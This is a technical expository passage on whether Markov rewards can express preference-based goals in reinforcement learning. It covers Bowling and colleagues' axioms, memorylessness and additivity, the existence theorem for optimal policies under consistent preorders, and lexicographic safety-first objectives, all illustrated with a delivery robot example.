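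The proof starts from the utility $u$ given by the first four axioms, which we can shift so that $u(\varepsilon)=0$. Define $r(t)=u(t)$, the utility of the history that consists of $t$ alone. In the fifth axiom, let $A$ give a history $h$ with certainty and let $B$ be the empty history. Both sides of the indifference have the same expected utility, and multiplying both by $1+\gamma(t)$ gives the recursion $u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)u(h)$. Conversely, if the recursion holds, then $u(t\cdot h)-\gamma(t)u(h)$ equals $r(t)$ for every $h$. It is therefore the same for any two histories, and rearranging that equality gives the fifth axiom.

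The customer who needs one parcel satisfies the fifth axiom, although the first reward we found for that goal depended on the past. Let a delivery have $r=1$ and $\gamma=0$, and let every other transition have $r=0$ and $\gamma=1$. The first delivery earns 1, and its discount wipes out everything afterwards, so nobody needs to remember anything. (A goal that needs two parcels does fail. Without an earlier delivery, one delivery is as worthless as none, but after a first delivery it makes all the difference. No $\gamma$ can turn a difference of zero into a difference of one.)

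In this theorem the discount comes from the preferences, whereas in most of reinforcement learning the designer chooses it separately, often for convenience. Discounts of 1 everywhere correspond to total or average reward, a constant below 1 gives the standard discounted sum, and a discount of 0 marks the end of an episode. Bowling and colleagues credit Pitis (2019) with the argument that a single fixed discount cannot capture every preference we might consider rational.

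The reward is also less flexible than a utility, since it is unique only up to multiplication by a positive constant. Adding a constant to the utility of every complete run leaves preferences unchanged, but adding 5 to the reward of every step can change them, because without discounting it raises the total reward of a hundred-step run by 450 more than that of a ten-step run.

Bowling and colleagues give a procedure for recovering the reward and the discount from comparisons. It sorts the empty history, the single transitions and each transition repeated twice, and then searches for break-even gambles. The repeated transitions determine the discount because $u(t\cdot t)=r(t)+\gamma(t)r(t)$. If $r(t)$ is zero, this equation doesn't determine $\gamma(t)$, and one would have to try a different continuation. The number of histories to sort depends on the numbers of observations and actions, not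 on the length of the runs.

The theorem relies on comparisons between histories of different lengths, since $t\cdot A$ is one step longer than $A$. A Direct Preference Process doesn't contain those comparisons. A Markov reward may still express the process's preference relation, but the theorem doesn't establish when it can.

### Out by one road and back by another

Besides the "steady state" example discussed earlier, Abel and his co-authors found a second kind of goal in 2021 that no Markov reward can express. Bowling and colleagues call it the "entailment" type, because how desirable an action is depends on what the agent does in other states. The example has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable only if it chooses different actions in the two states.

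Suppose the robot drives from the depot to a customer and back, and can take either a north road or a south road each way. For security reasons, the designer wants it to go by one road and return by the other, in either order.

A Markov reward can easily favour one of the good plans. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out, if the goal is a single deterministic policy that depends only on the state, a reward of +1 for its action and −1 for any other will do. The trouble starts when both good plans must beat both bad ones. Let $t$ be leaving the depot by the north road and $t'$ leaving by the south road, and let $N$ and $S$ be returning by the north and south roads. The designer's preferences are

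$$t\cdot S\succ t\cdot N\qquad\text{and}\qquad t'\cdot N\succ t'\cdot S.$$

Adding a transition at the front can never reverse a preference, so the first comparison requires $S\succ N$ and the second requires $N\succ S$. These cannot both hold, so no choice of discounts satisfies the fifth axiom. Bowling and colleagues spell out only the first comparison, which does not produce a contradiction without the second.

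This designer's preference satisfies the other four axioms. A utility of 1 for different roads and 0 for the same road represents the preference, and a reward that depends on which road the robot took on the way out can assign these values.

### Memorylessness and additivity

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had looked for a fifth axiom a year earlier. They work in Markov decision processes without a reward. Their first proposal, memorylessness, is that the past should make no difference to a comparison of futures. In Bowling and colleagues' notation, for every transition $t$,

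$$A\succeq B\iff t\cdot A\succeq t\cdot B.$$

Suppose that adding a transition $t$ to the front of every trajectory leaves all preferences unchanged. Together with the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, this gives each transition a reward $r(t)$ and a positive multiplier $m(t)$, with $u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+m(t)u(h)$. The equation holds because $u(t\cdot h)$ and $u(h)$ are two utilities for the same preferences, so the first must be a positive multiple $m(t)$ of the second plus a constant $r(t)$.

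The multiplier can be larger than 1. For example, if the robot hitches up a trailer that doubles the value of every later trip, that transition has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 2. Temporal $\gamma$-indifference excludes this because $\gamma$ is at most 1. Memorylessness excludes the customer who needs one parcel, and who therefore prefers a delivery to no delivery only until the first one arrives. Bowling and colleagues state that the two axioms are equivalent if $\gamma(t)$ may be any non-negative number, but their proof assumes that $\gamma(t)$ is positive, and the customer's zero discount is a counterexample. Shakerinava and colleagues later revised memorylessness to allow such cases. In their version, a transition either preserves all comparisons or makes everything after it a tie, and they call the second kind terminal.

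Neither axiom is enough for a plain sum of rewards, with no multiplier at all. For that, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use a stronger condition, additivity. For any two beginnings $h_1$ and $h_2$, distributions $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$, and probability $p$,

$$\begin{aligned}&p(h_1\cdot A)+(1-p)C\succeq p(h_1\cdot B)+(1-p)D\\ \iff\ &p(h_2\cdot A)+(1-p)C\succeq p(h_2\cdot B)+(1-p)D.\end{aligned}$$

In that setting, $h_1$ and $h_2$ must end in the state where $A$ and $B$ start. Additivity lets us swap the beginning in one branch of a gamble even when the other branches differ.

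Discounting breaks this condition. Suppose a delivery is worth 1, a wait halves the value of what follows, and two options each depend on a fair coin flip. The first option gives a delivery on heads and nothing on tails, so it is worth 0.5. The second gives nothing on heads and a delivery with probability 3/4 on tails, so it is worth 0.375, and the first is better. Adding a wait before the heads outcome in both options lowers the first to 0.25 and leaves the second at 0.375, so the preference reverses. Memorylessness allows this reversal, since a delivery after a wait is still better than nothing after a wait.

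Additivity also implies that a better first half followed by a better second half makes a better run. Memorylessness does not guarantee this. For example, a first half A might have reward 2 and multiply later reward by 1/2, while another first half B has reward 1 and multiplies later reward by 1. A is better alone, but A followed by a second half with reward 10 totals 2 + 5 = 7, while B followed by a second half with reward 9 totals 1 + 9 = 10.

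The table compares the forms that the utility takes when the other four axioms also hold.

| Added axiom | Utility of $t$ followed by $h$ | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Additivity | $r(t)+u(h)$ | 1 |
| Temporal $\gamma$-indifference | $r(t)+\gamma(t)u(h)$ | 0 to 1 |
| Memorylessness, 2022 version | $r(t)+m(t)u(h)$ | Any positive number |
| Memorylessness, 2025 version | $r(t)+m(t)u(h)$ | Zero or any positive number |

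Additivity is useful when people always compare runs from the same starting state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that these comparisons determine the preferences between all runs that start from any state the agent can reach. This is because the value of a later segment is the value of a run that ends with it minus the value of the part of the run before the segment.

They also consider a still stronger axiom, path-obliviousness, under which only the first and final states matter. The utility of a run is then $\phi(s')-\phi(s)$, where $s$ is the first state, $s'$ is the final state, and $\phi$ is some function of the state. They suggest that chess and freestyle swimming fit this description, while in gymnastics and diving what matters is how the athlete reaches the final state.

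### The axioms as premises

Bowling and colleagues gave the reward hypothesis an exact form. Under their definitions, a Markov reward can express a goal if and only if the goal satisfies all five axioms. Anyone who believes the hypothesis without restriction must therefore accept all five for every goal, and some are harder to accept than others.

Completeness is open to doubt because some goods may have no common scale. Abel and Ho cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that not all experiences are comparable, and the economist Robert Aumann, who developed utility theory without completeness in 1962. An agent has to do something, which gives its designer a reason to decide anyway. But a forced choice shows only what the agent does, and the designer may still have no view about which option is better.

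Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, use biology to argue against completeness. Evolution produces organisms that live in different niches, and there is no fact about whether grass is better than grasshoppers. On their account, an organism's ultimate goal is to persist and replicate. They regard this goal as a threshold to meet, which allows no complete ordering and so no scalar reward.

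A threshold probably does not have this consequence. It divides outcomes into those that pass and those that fail. If all the passes tie with each other, and all the failures do too, a utility of 1 for passing and 0 for failing represents a preference for the higher chance of survival, and that preference is complete. The lack of a ranking between species also does not show that a single grasshopper's possible futures are incomparable.

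Transitivity is harder to doubt for a single person with a settled goal than for a group, and Bowling and colleagues simply state that no coherent goal can involve cyclical preferences. Suppose three customers share a robot. The first ranks a fast delivery above a cheap one and a cheap one above a quiet one. The second has the order cheap, quiet, fast, and the third has quiet, fast, cheap. Two of the three then prefer fast to cheap, two prefer cheap to quiet, and two prefer quiet to fast, so the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each customer's are consistent. A designer who wants a transitive goal here needs a way other than majority voting to combine the three rankings.

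Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend independence by imagining the mixture as two stages. Someone has already tossed a coin but hasn't revealed the result. If it landed heads, you get $C$ whatever you choose. If it landed tails, you get $A$ or $B$, whichever you chose. Your choice matters only if the coin landed tails, so if you prefer $A$ to $B$ you should choose $A$.

This argument is strong for anyone who cares only about what actually happens, but weaker for someone whose goal concerns the whole distribution. Hamidi and Deacon describe an animal that gathers as much food as it can while keeping its risk of death below a limit. Always going to a dangerous feeding ground may exceed that limit, while going only half the time may not. Mixing in a safe option can then reverse a preference, as it can under many constrained and risk-sensitive objectives. Bowling and colleagues accept that someone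 might reject independence, but they find it much harder to reject one of its consequences, that the best way to continue after some history should stay the same once that history has actually happened.

The main case against continuity is an outcome so bad that no chance of it is acceptable. Shakerinava and colleagues formalise this as a "Safety First" axiom, under which any distribution with a positive probability of the terrible outcome is worse than every safe one. If a crash is that bad, a safe fast delivery is better than a safe slow one, but a fast delivery with any chance of a crash is worse than both. No probability of a crash makes the fast delivery exactly as good as the safe slow one. The utilities must then be lists of numbers, compared entry by entry.

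According to the paper itself, goals with no trade-offs at all may be uncommon in practice, and a single number may suffice when the environment is known and fixed. In the robot example, with rewards of 10 and 6 for fast and slow deliveries, the path beats a road with crash probability $c$ whenever the penalty for a crash exceeds $4/c-10$. This threshold is the 390 found earlier for one crash in a hundred, and 3,999,990 for one in a million. A designer who knows the smallest risk the robot will ever face can therefore choose a large enough penalty.

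The fifth axiom, memorylessness, has less to do with rationality than the others. A designer can reasonably want the robot to come back by a different road. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh motivate the axiom by noting that in a Markov environment the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, and they find it reasonable that it should also contain everything needed to compare futures. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because the designer may care which road the robot has already used even when the state of the roads is all one needs to predict the journey.

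The better argument for the axiom is practical. Abel and Ho observe that Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, and that researchers have arguably chosen rules for combining rewards because those rules make values easy to compute. When a goal violates the axiom, a designer may still be able to write it as a reward based on features that record the relevant part of the past.

### People who break the axioms

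A familiar objection is that people do not behave as the axioms require. Bowling and colleagues cite work by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and Philip Johnson-Laird on how human behaviour departs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's model. They also give their own example of someone who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days but, when the hundredth day comes, takes the $100 instead of waiting one more day. A single relation satisfying the fifth axiom cannot account for both choices, because discounts between 0 and 1 cannot make a hundred days of waiting reverse a preference.

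Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from the behaviour that emerges in pursuing it. Irrational behaviour therefore does not show that the goal behind it is irrational. A chess player who loses her queen by mistake still wants to win, and the person who takes the $100 may have had a coherent goal and failed to stick to it.

That seems right, but it leaves open whether people's goals do satisfy the axioms. Bowling and colleagues' result assumes goals that people can express rationally. The reply is also harder to apply when the only evidence of a goal is what people choose. If someone's comparisons violate independence, a designer can treat the violation as a mistake or as part of the goal, but may not be able to tell which it is from the comparisons alone. Colaço Carr and colleagues consider the assumption that a reward underlies people's preferences both unrealistic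 and hard to verify. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh similarly warn that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an agent's behaviour, may produce an inadequate reward unless the agent's preferences satisfy additivity as well as the four classical axioms.

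## When an optimal policy exists

No reward can express a goal that violates one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, but such a goal may still have an optimal policy. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that completeness and transitivity do not guarantee one, even though together they guarantee a best option in any finite list. An optimal policy must be best from every attainable history, and a relation that satisfies both axioms can favour one plan at the start of a run and a conflicting plan partway through.

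### A total preorder with no optimal policy

Their counterexample has two observations, $o_0$ and $o_1$, two actions, $a_0$ and $a_1$, and two steps. Every run starts with $o_0$, and each later observation is $o_0$ or $o_1$ with equal chance, whatever the agent does. Let $h$ be the history $o_0,a_0,o_0$, and let $N(A)$ be the expected number of times that $a_1$ occurs under a distribution $A$. The designer prefers distributions with a higher value of

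$$\varphi(A)=\begin{cases}N(A) & \text{if a run drawn from } A \text{ is certain to begin with } h,\\ -N(A) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The designer wants $a_1$ if the run is certain to begin with $h$ and wants to avoid $a_1$ if there is any doubt. The relation is complete and transitive because $\varphi$ is a number.

No policy can guarantee $h$ from the start of a run, because even if the agent takes $a_0$, the next observation is $o_1$ half the time. The best plan from the start is therefore never to take $a_1$, which gives $\varphi=0$. Once $h$ has happened, every trajectory that can still occur begins with $h$, so the agent should then take $a_1$.

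| Policy | $\varphi$ from the start | $\varphi$ from $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| Never take $a_1$ | 0 | 0 |
| Take $a_1$ only after $h$ | −1/2 | 1 |

Randomising does not help. If the agent avoids $a_1$ everywhere else but takes it after $h$ with probability $q$, then $\varphi$ is $-q/2$ evaluated from the start and $q$ evaluated from $h$. The first value is highest at $q=0$ and the second at $q=1$, so no policy is optimal.

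Dynamic programming rests on Richard Bellman's (1957) principle of optimality: after the first decision of an optimal plan, the remaining decisions are optimal for the situation the agent has reached. The principle fails for this goal, which treats a 99.9% chance of $h$ as the opposite of certainty. Nobody is likely to want such a goal, but one that trades average performance against variance can lead to the same kind of conflict.

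The designer's preference violates consistency, the requirement that mixing two distributions with the same third one never reverses the preference between them. Take three trajectories, each occurring with certainty:

- $A$: $o_0,a_0,o_0,a_1,o_0$
- $B$: $o_0,a_0,o_0,a_0,o_0$
- $C$: $o_0,a_0,o_1,a_0,o_0$

$A$ is better than $B$, since $\varphi(A)=1$ and $\varphi(B)=0$. But $\tfrac12A+\tfrac12C$ has $\varphi=-\tfrac12$, while $\tfrac12B+\tfrac12C$ has $\varphi=0$, so mixing with $C$ reverses the preference. (Colaço Carr and colleagues use a third trajectory that starts with $o_1$, which cannot happen in this environment. The $C$ above is attainable, and the theorem that follows is only about attainable trajectories.)

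### The existence theorem

Write $D^\pi(h\cdot a)$ for the distribution that results from starting at $h$, taking action $a$ once and following $\pi$ from then on. Suppose that $\succeq$ is a total, consistent preorder on the distributions over attainable trajectories. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that

- there is a deterministic optimal policy, and
- a policy $\pi$ is optimal if $D^\pi(h)\succeq D^\pi(h\cdot a)$ for every attainable history $h$ of length less than $T$ and every action $a$.

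The second part gives a one-step test for optimality. A policy is optimal if the agent cannot do better anywhere by choosing one action differently and then going back to the policy, so we do not need to compare it with every other policy.

The theorem does not require continuity, and it requires only half of independence. It therefore allows goals that no reward can express, such as avoiding an unacceptable risk regardless of what must be given up, or using a second criterion only to break ties.

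It also does not require coherent preferences about trajectories that cannot happen. In the one-step delivery example, the designer needs coherent preferences only for distributions over *fast*, *slow* and *crash*. Changing the environment's probabilities may change which policy is optimal, but an optimal policy still exists as long as the same trajectories are attainable.

### Mixing several preferences at once

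The proof needs a lemma. Suppose that $A_i\succeq B_i$ for each $i$ from 1 to $n$, and that the weights $\alpha_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_iA_i\ \succeq\ \sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_iB_i.$$

Consistency lets us replace one component of a mixture, so we replace them one at a time. For three components,

$$\begin{aligned}\alpha_1A_1+\alpha_2A_2+\alpha_3A_3&\succeq\alpha_1B_1+\alpha_2A_2+\alpha_3A_3\\&\succeq\alpha_1B_1+\alpha_2B_2+\alpha_3A_3\\&\succeq\alpha_1B_1+\alpha_2B_2+\alpha_3B_3.\end{aligned}$$

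When we replace $A_1$ with $B_1$, everything else in the mixture stays the same. We can treat the rest as a single distribution $C=(\alpha_2A_2+\alpha_3A_3)/(1-\alpha_1)$ with weight $1-\alpha_1$, and consistency then gives the comparison directly. The other replacements work the same way, and transitivity joins them up. (A component with weight 0 makes no difference, and if one component has weight 1 there is nothing to mix.)

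### Backward induction

Let $\pi$ be a policy that passes the one-step test. We want to show that $D^\pi(h)\succeq D^{\pi'}(h)$ for every attainable history $h$ and every other policy $\pi'$. We start at the end of the run and work backward.

If $h$ is a complete trajectory, there is nothing left to decide. Both distributions put all their probability on $h$, so they tie.

Now suppose that the claim holds for all attainable histories of length $t+1$, and let $h$ be an attainable history of length $t$. There are finitely many actions and the relation is a total preorder, so some action $a^*$ makes $D^\pi(h\cdot a^*)$ at least as good as $D^\pi(h\cdot a)$ for every $a$. Then

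$$\begin{aligned}D^\pi(h)&\succeq D^\pi(h\cdot a^*)\\&\succeq\sum_a\pi'(a\mid h)\,D^\pi(h\cdot a)\\&=\sum_a\pi'(a\mid h)\sum_o\rho(o\mid h,a)\,D^\pi\big(h\cdot(a,o)\big)\\&\succeq\sum_a\pi'(a\mid h)\sum_o\rho(o\mid h,a)\,D^{\pi'}\big(h\cdot(a,o)\big)\\&=D^{\pi'}(h).\end{aligned}$$

The top line is the one-step test. The next line follows from applying the lemma to the actions, because a mixture of options that are no better than $a^*$ is itself no better than $a^*$. The agent therefore never gains by choosing randomly between actions. This step is one of the two places where the proof uses consistency.

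The proof also uses consistency in the last comparison, where we replace $\pi$ with $\pi'$ after every possible next observation. By assumption, $\pi$ is at least as good from each of those longer histories, so by the lemma it is at least as good for the whole mixture. (Observations that cannot follow $h$ have weight 0, so what happens after them doesn't matter.) Here consistency means that improving what happens after one observation can't make the whole worse. This fails in the counterexample, where taking $a_1$ after $h$ is an improvement from $h$ but lowers $\varphi$ from the start.

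This shows that any policy that passes the test is optimal. We can build one by working backward. We first choose a best action at each history with one action left. We then move back one step at a time to the start, choosing a best action at each history given the choices already made for later steps. The resulting policy is deterministic, and no single change improves it because it takes a best action at every history.

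In the delivery robot example, the robot can choose to speed at the halfway point of the road, and the designer wants the lowest possible chance of a crash. The construction starts at the halfway point, where the robot should keep to the speed limit. It then moves back to the depot, where the robot chooses between the road and the path. Taking the road and keeping to the limit has a 1% chance of a crash, while the path has none, so the robot takes the path.

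The number of comparisons avoided grows quickly with the number of decisions. With two observations, two actions and two steps, the agent acts at ten histories, so finding an optimal policy among the 1,024 deterministic ones takes at most ten comparisons, one for each history.

### Every optimal policy passes the test

The one-step test is also necessary. Let $\pi$ be optimal, and let $\pi'$ take action $a$ at some attainable history $h$ but agree with $\pi$ everywhere else. Histories never recur within a run, so $\pi'$ behaves like $\pi$ after taking $a$, and $D^{\pi'}(h)=D^\pi(h\cdot a)$. Since $\pi$ is optimal, $D^\pi(h)\succeq D^{\pi'}(h)=D^\pi(h\cdot a)$, which is the test. This direction does not require consistency, or even transitivity.

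Without consistency, though, a policy can pass the one-step test and still not be optimal. In the counterexample, consider the policy that takes $a_1$ after $h$ and $a_0$ everywhere else. It makes the best choice at $h$. After any other first step, the designer wants to avoid $a_1$, and the policy does. At the start, taking $a_0$ gives $\varphi=-\tfrac12$, while taking $a_1$ would give $-1$. No single change of action improves the policy when judged from the history where the change is made, yet never taking $a_1$ is better from the start. The one-step test misses this improvement because it doesn't evaluate a change at $h$ from the start.

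### Bellman's equation

Now suppose that a reward $r$ expresses the relation. The relation then satisfies independence, and therefore consistency, so the theorem applies. Let $V_\pi(h)$ be the expected reward from $h$ onwards, including $r(h)$ itself, when the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent instead takes action $a$ at $h$ and then follows $\pi$, the expected reward from $h$ onwards is

$$Q_\pi(h,a)=r(h)+\sum_o\rho(o\mid h,a)\,V_\pi\big(h\cdot(a,o)\big).$$

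Both options have the same past, so the rewards collected before $h$ cancel. The test $D^\pi(h)\succeq D^\pi(h\cdot a)$ then becomes $V_\pi(h)\ge Q_\pi(h,a)$ for every $a$. But $V_\pi(h)$ is the average of the numbers $Q_\pi(h,a)$, weighted by how likely the policy is to choose each action, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. The policy passes the test at $h$ if and only if

$$V_\pi(h)=\max_{a}\Big(r(h)+\sum_o\rho(o\mid h,a)\,V_\pi\big(h\cdot(a,o)\big)\Big).$$

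This is Bellman's optimality equation, the basis of most of reinforcement learning. A policy is optimal if and only if the equation holds at every attainable history of length less than $T$. Colaço Carr and colleagues present this as an immediate consequence of their theorem, but the "only if" half comes from the one-step deviation above, which they do not state in their theorem.

For the robot with rewards of 10, 6 and −100, keeping to the speed limit from the halfway point has an expected reward of 8.9, as before, and speeding has an expected reward of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8. The value at the halfway point is therefore 8.9, and so is the value of taking the road from the depot. The path has a value of 6, so this robot takes the road.

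In this calculation, one number summarizes the entire future after the halfway point. A general preference relation provides no such number, so the backward induction has to carry a whole distribution over trajectories from each step to the one before. A reward therefore still has a large practical advantage, even though an optimal policy can exist without one.

### Limits of the theorem

The induction starts from the last step, so it cannot be used when the horizon is infinite. In that case, even a goal with an ordinary utility function can lack an optimal policy. Suppose a robot can stop and collect a prize at any step, and the prize at step $n$ is worth $1-1/n$. Every plan has an expected prize of less than 1, so some plan that waits longer does better.

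Infinitely many actions cause a similar problem. If the robot may choose any speed below the limit, and faster is always better, it has no best speed. Infinitely many observations cause a problem for the lemma instead, because replacing the components of an infinite mixture one at a time never finishes. Colaço Carr and colleagues leave infinite sets of actions and observations, which they note robotics needs, to future work.

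The theorem's backward construction finds an optimal policy, but it requires knowing the environment's probabilities and being able to say which of two complicated distributions is better at every attainable history. With two observations, two actions and ten steps, the agent has to act at up to 699,050 histories. An agent usually has to discover the probabilities by acting in the environment, and people who give feedback usually compare a few individual runs, so the theorem does not provide a learning method.

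Colaço Carr and colleagues also don't show that an optimal policy exists only if the relation is consistent. They call a total, consistent preorder a "minimal and robust assumption" for developing the theory, but it isn't strictly minimal. Suppose the designer wants exactly half of the robot's deliveries to be slow, and ranks distributions by how close the probability of *slow* is to 1/2. Let $R$ be the road, which is never slow, and $P$ the path, which always is. Then $\tfrac12R+\tfrac12P$ is better than $P$. If we mix each equally with $R$, their probabilities of *slow* become 1/4 and 1/2 respectively, and the preference reverses. The relation is therefore inconsistent, but the robot still has an optimal policy, which is to choose its route by tossing a fair coin at the depot.

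None of the robot's deterministic policies is optimal for this designer, but a deterministic optimal policy can exist even when the preference relation is inconsistent. If an agent has only one action, for example, it has only one policy, and any complete relation makes that policy optimal. An inconsistency causes trouble only if the environment gives the agent a choice that exposes it. A designer who knows the environment may therefore be able to accept an inconsistent relation, but consistency is the safer requirement for a goal that should work in many environments.

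### Separate preferences for each state

The separate preferences in Mitten's 1974 model apply to what Colaço Carr and colleagues call "intermediate policies", so nobody has to rank distributions that the agent could never produce. But these preferences can conflict. As in the counterexample, a designer could prefer $a_0$ after $h$ when judging from the start and $a_1$ when judging from $h$. Such a model therefore needs a further condition linking the preferences at one state to those at the next.

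A Direct Preference Process uses the same preference relation at every history, because each $D^\pi(h)$ is a distribution over complete trajectories. Consistency links the preferences at different histories. Colaço Carr and colleagues write that in earlier models it is unclear whether the assumptions about preferences already imply a reward. For a Direct Preference Process, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem determines whether they do.

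### Recursion with other kinds of return

Another way to generalise Bellman's equation is to keep a score for each run but change how the score adds up or how the agent treats chance. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, start with a return for each trajectory and an aggregation rule that turns a distribution over returns into a single number. The usual rule is to take the expected value. They derive a recursive equation for the value of a policy from three conditions:

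- The next observation depends on the past only through a summary that the agent can update at each step. (The full history always qualifies, though it may be too large to be useful.)
- The return of a run combines one-step returns by an associative operation, such as adding them or taking the smallest.
- Aggregating over chance in stages gives the same result as aggregating all at once, and a return that is already certain can come outside the aggregation.

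Suppose the aggregation rule also never gives a lower value when every return rises, and the same holds for the operation that combines a certain return with later value. Then the optimal value satisfies a version of Bellman's optimality equation. This result assumes that some policy attains the optimal value, so it does not prove that an optimal policy exists.

The part of the third condition about stages is closely related to consistency. Suppose that returns are ordinary numbers and that we replace one component of a mixture with a better one. When we aggregate in stages, the value of that component rises and the value of the rest stays the same, so the overall value cannot fall. One example is the rule that judges a policy by its worst possible return. The worst case of a mixture is the worst of its components' worst cases, so this rule works in stages and is consistent.

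Judging a policy by the average of its worst half of outcomes does not work in stages, because mixing two options with the same third one can reverse which is better. Suppose one option always scores 1 and another scores 0 or 10 with equal chance. Their worst halves average 1 and 0, so the first is better. If each option is then replaced half the time by a certain 10, the worst halves average 1 and 5, so the second is better. Rosas and colleagues show that this rule, known as conditional value at risk, can be written as an ordinary expectation that gives all the weight to the worst outcomes. But which outcomes are worst depends on the returns and on the policy, so the weights can't be fixed in advance.

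Their framework covers endless runs and, with suitable changes, uncertainty without definite probabilities, while the existence theorem covers neither. But their aggregation rule always produces a real number, even though the returns can belong to any ordered set, including a partially ordered one. As we saw earlier, real numbers can't represent a preference over all distributions that puts safety first and uses speed only to break ties. The existence theorem still applies to this preference because it is total and consistent.

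### Keeping a running summary

In *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) keep the reward at each step and change only how the rewards combine. Their method works back from the end of a run, using each reward to update a small summary they call a statistic. To compute a mean, for instance, the statistic holds the number of rewards and their sum. A policy is optimal if its statistic is at least as good as any other policy's from every state, where "at least as good" can be any preorder on statistics. They derive an optimality equation that the best statistic satisfies.

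A policy that is optimal from every state may not exist, even in a deterministic environment. Suppose that a robot prefers trajectories with a higher mean reward per step. It first receives a reward of −10, then chooses between one step with a reward of 2 and ten steps with a total reward of 19. From the moment of choice, the short option has the higher mean, 2 against 1.9. Over the whole run, the long option has the higher mean, about 0.82 against −4. The policy that is optimal from the start is therefore not optimal from the moment of choice.

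This conflict disappears in a Direct Preference Process because each distribution $D^\pi(h)$ covers complete trajectories, including the cost already incurred. The long option is therefore better at both points, but the robot has to remember the cost, or at least the count and the sum so far.

Randomness adds another difficulty, because combining rewards and then taking an expectation can give a different result from taking expectations first and then combining them. If two independent fair coin tosses each give a reward of 0 or 1, the expected maximum is 3/4, but the maximum of the expected rewards is 1/2. Tang and colleagues point out that early work on maximising the largest reward confused these two quantities. They extend their recursion to random environments by tracking the distribution of the statistic, but leave a full study of that case to future work.

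Their experiments show how much the choice of rule affects behaviour. In a simulated moon landing, a lander trained to maximise the sum of its rewards minus their variance stayed in the air until the attempt ended, because good and bad landings both bring unusually large rewards or penalties, which raise the variance. In a portfolio task, they trained an agent directly on the Sharpe ratio, which divides average return by its volatility. The agent reached a mean ratio of 1.12 on test data over five training runs, against 0.48 and 0.29 for two earlier methods. The standard deviations were between 0.79 and 1.22, so these results are weak evidence at best that the agent outperforms the earlier methods.

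## Goals with an optimal policy but no reward

A goal that violates independence or continuity has no reward, but it can still meet the conditions of the existence theorem. The delivery robot's designer might have any of three such goals: to treat every chance of a crash as unacceptable, to put safety first and use speed only to break ties, or to judge each plan by its worst possible run. Under all three, the robot takes the path whenever the road has any chance of a crash and the path has none, but the goals differ when every option carries some risk.

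### Unacceptable risk

Colaço Carr and colleagues construct a goal under which any chance of a forbidden event makes a distribution worse than every distribution without it. Let $E$ be the set of trajectories that contain the event, let $A(E)$ be its probability under $A$, and let $u$ be a utility for trajectories. The designer prefers distributions with a higher value of

$$\varphi(A)=\begin{cases}\sum_{\omega}A(\omega)\,u(\omega) & \text{if } A(E)=0,\\ \beta e^{A(E)} & \text{if } A(E)>0,\end{cases}$$

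where $e$ is the constant 2.718… and $\beta$ is a number smaller than every value of $u$. The paper states no other condition on $\beta$, but the formula needs $\beta$ to be negative. Suppose that *fast* is worth 10, *slow* 6 and *crash* 0, and that $\beta=-1$. The path then scores 6, a road with a 1% chance of a crash scores about −1.01, a road with a 2% chance scores −1.02, and a certain crash scores −2.72. Safe options come first, and among risky ones less risk is better. With $\beta=5$ and a crash worth 5.5, which the stated condition allows, a certain crash would score 13.6 and beat a certain fast delivery.

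With a negative $\beta$, the relation is consistent. If $A\succeq B$, then a crash is no more likely under $A$ than under $B$, and this remains true after we mix both with the same $C$. So if either mixture carries any risk of a crash, the one with $A$ is still at least as good. If neither does, $\varphi$ is an ordinary expected utility, and mixing cannot reverse the preference.

However, independence fails. A guaranteed fast delivery is better than a guaranteed slow one, but if we mix each with a 1% chance of a crash, both score −1.01 and neither is preferred. Continuity also fails. A gamble between *fast* and *crash* scores 10 if the chance of a crash is zero and less than −1 otherwise, so no such gamble scores 6, the value of *slow*.

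The tie means that speed no longer counts once a plan carries risk. How much this matters depends on when the robot chooses. Suppose it must cross an icy bridge, with a 1% chance of a crash, and then choose a fast or slow delivery. The two plans tie at the depot. After the crossing no crash can happen, so a fast delivery scores 10 and a slow one 6. An optimal policy must be best from every attainable history, so it delivers fast. But if the robot has to choose at the depot between two equally icy bridges, one leading to a fast delivery and the other to a slow one, either choice is optimal.

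### Speed as a tie-breaker

The second goal uses two utilities, $u_1$ and $u_2$. The designer prefers the distribution with the higher expected $u_1$, and compares expected $u_2$ only if the distributions tie on expected $u_1$. For the robot, $u_1$ can be −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, while $u_2$ measures speed. Many everyday instructions have this form, such as reaching a destination if at all possible and, as a second priority, doing so quickly.

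We saw earlier that no assignment of a single number to each distribution can represent a preference of this kind. The preference still satisfies independence. Mixing $A$ and $B$ with $C$ in the same proportion shrinks their differences in $u_1$ and $u_2$ by the same factor, so the same difference still decides the comparison. The only axiom it violates is continuity, which fails whenever no chance of a crash, however small, is acceptable.

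Economists studied such preferences long before they appeared in reinforcement learning. *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) describes work by John Chipman on investors who first minimise the probability of ruin and then, among equally safe portfolios, maximise expected wealth. Chipman also considered people who first maximise their chance of reaching some target level of wealth. He offered this to explain why the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

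A tie-breaker has little effect in practice because exact ties are rare. If one road has a 1% chance of a crash and another has a 1.0001% chance, the robot should take the safer road even if it is ten times slower. Treating nearly equal risks as equal does not solve the problem, because the preferences can then form a cycle. Suppose that three routes have crash probabilities of 1%, 1.4% and 1.8%, that each riskier route is faster, and that differences of less than half a percentage point count as ties. The robot then prefers the 1.8% route to the 1.4% route and the 1.4% route to the 1% route because of speed, but prefers the 1% route to the 1.8% route because of safety.

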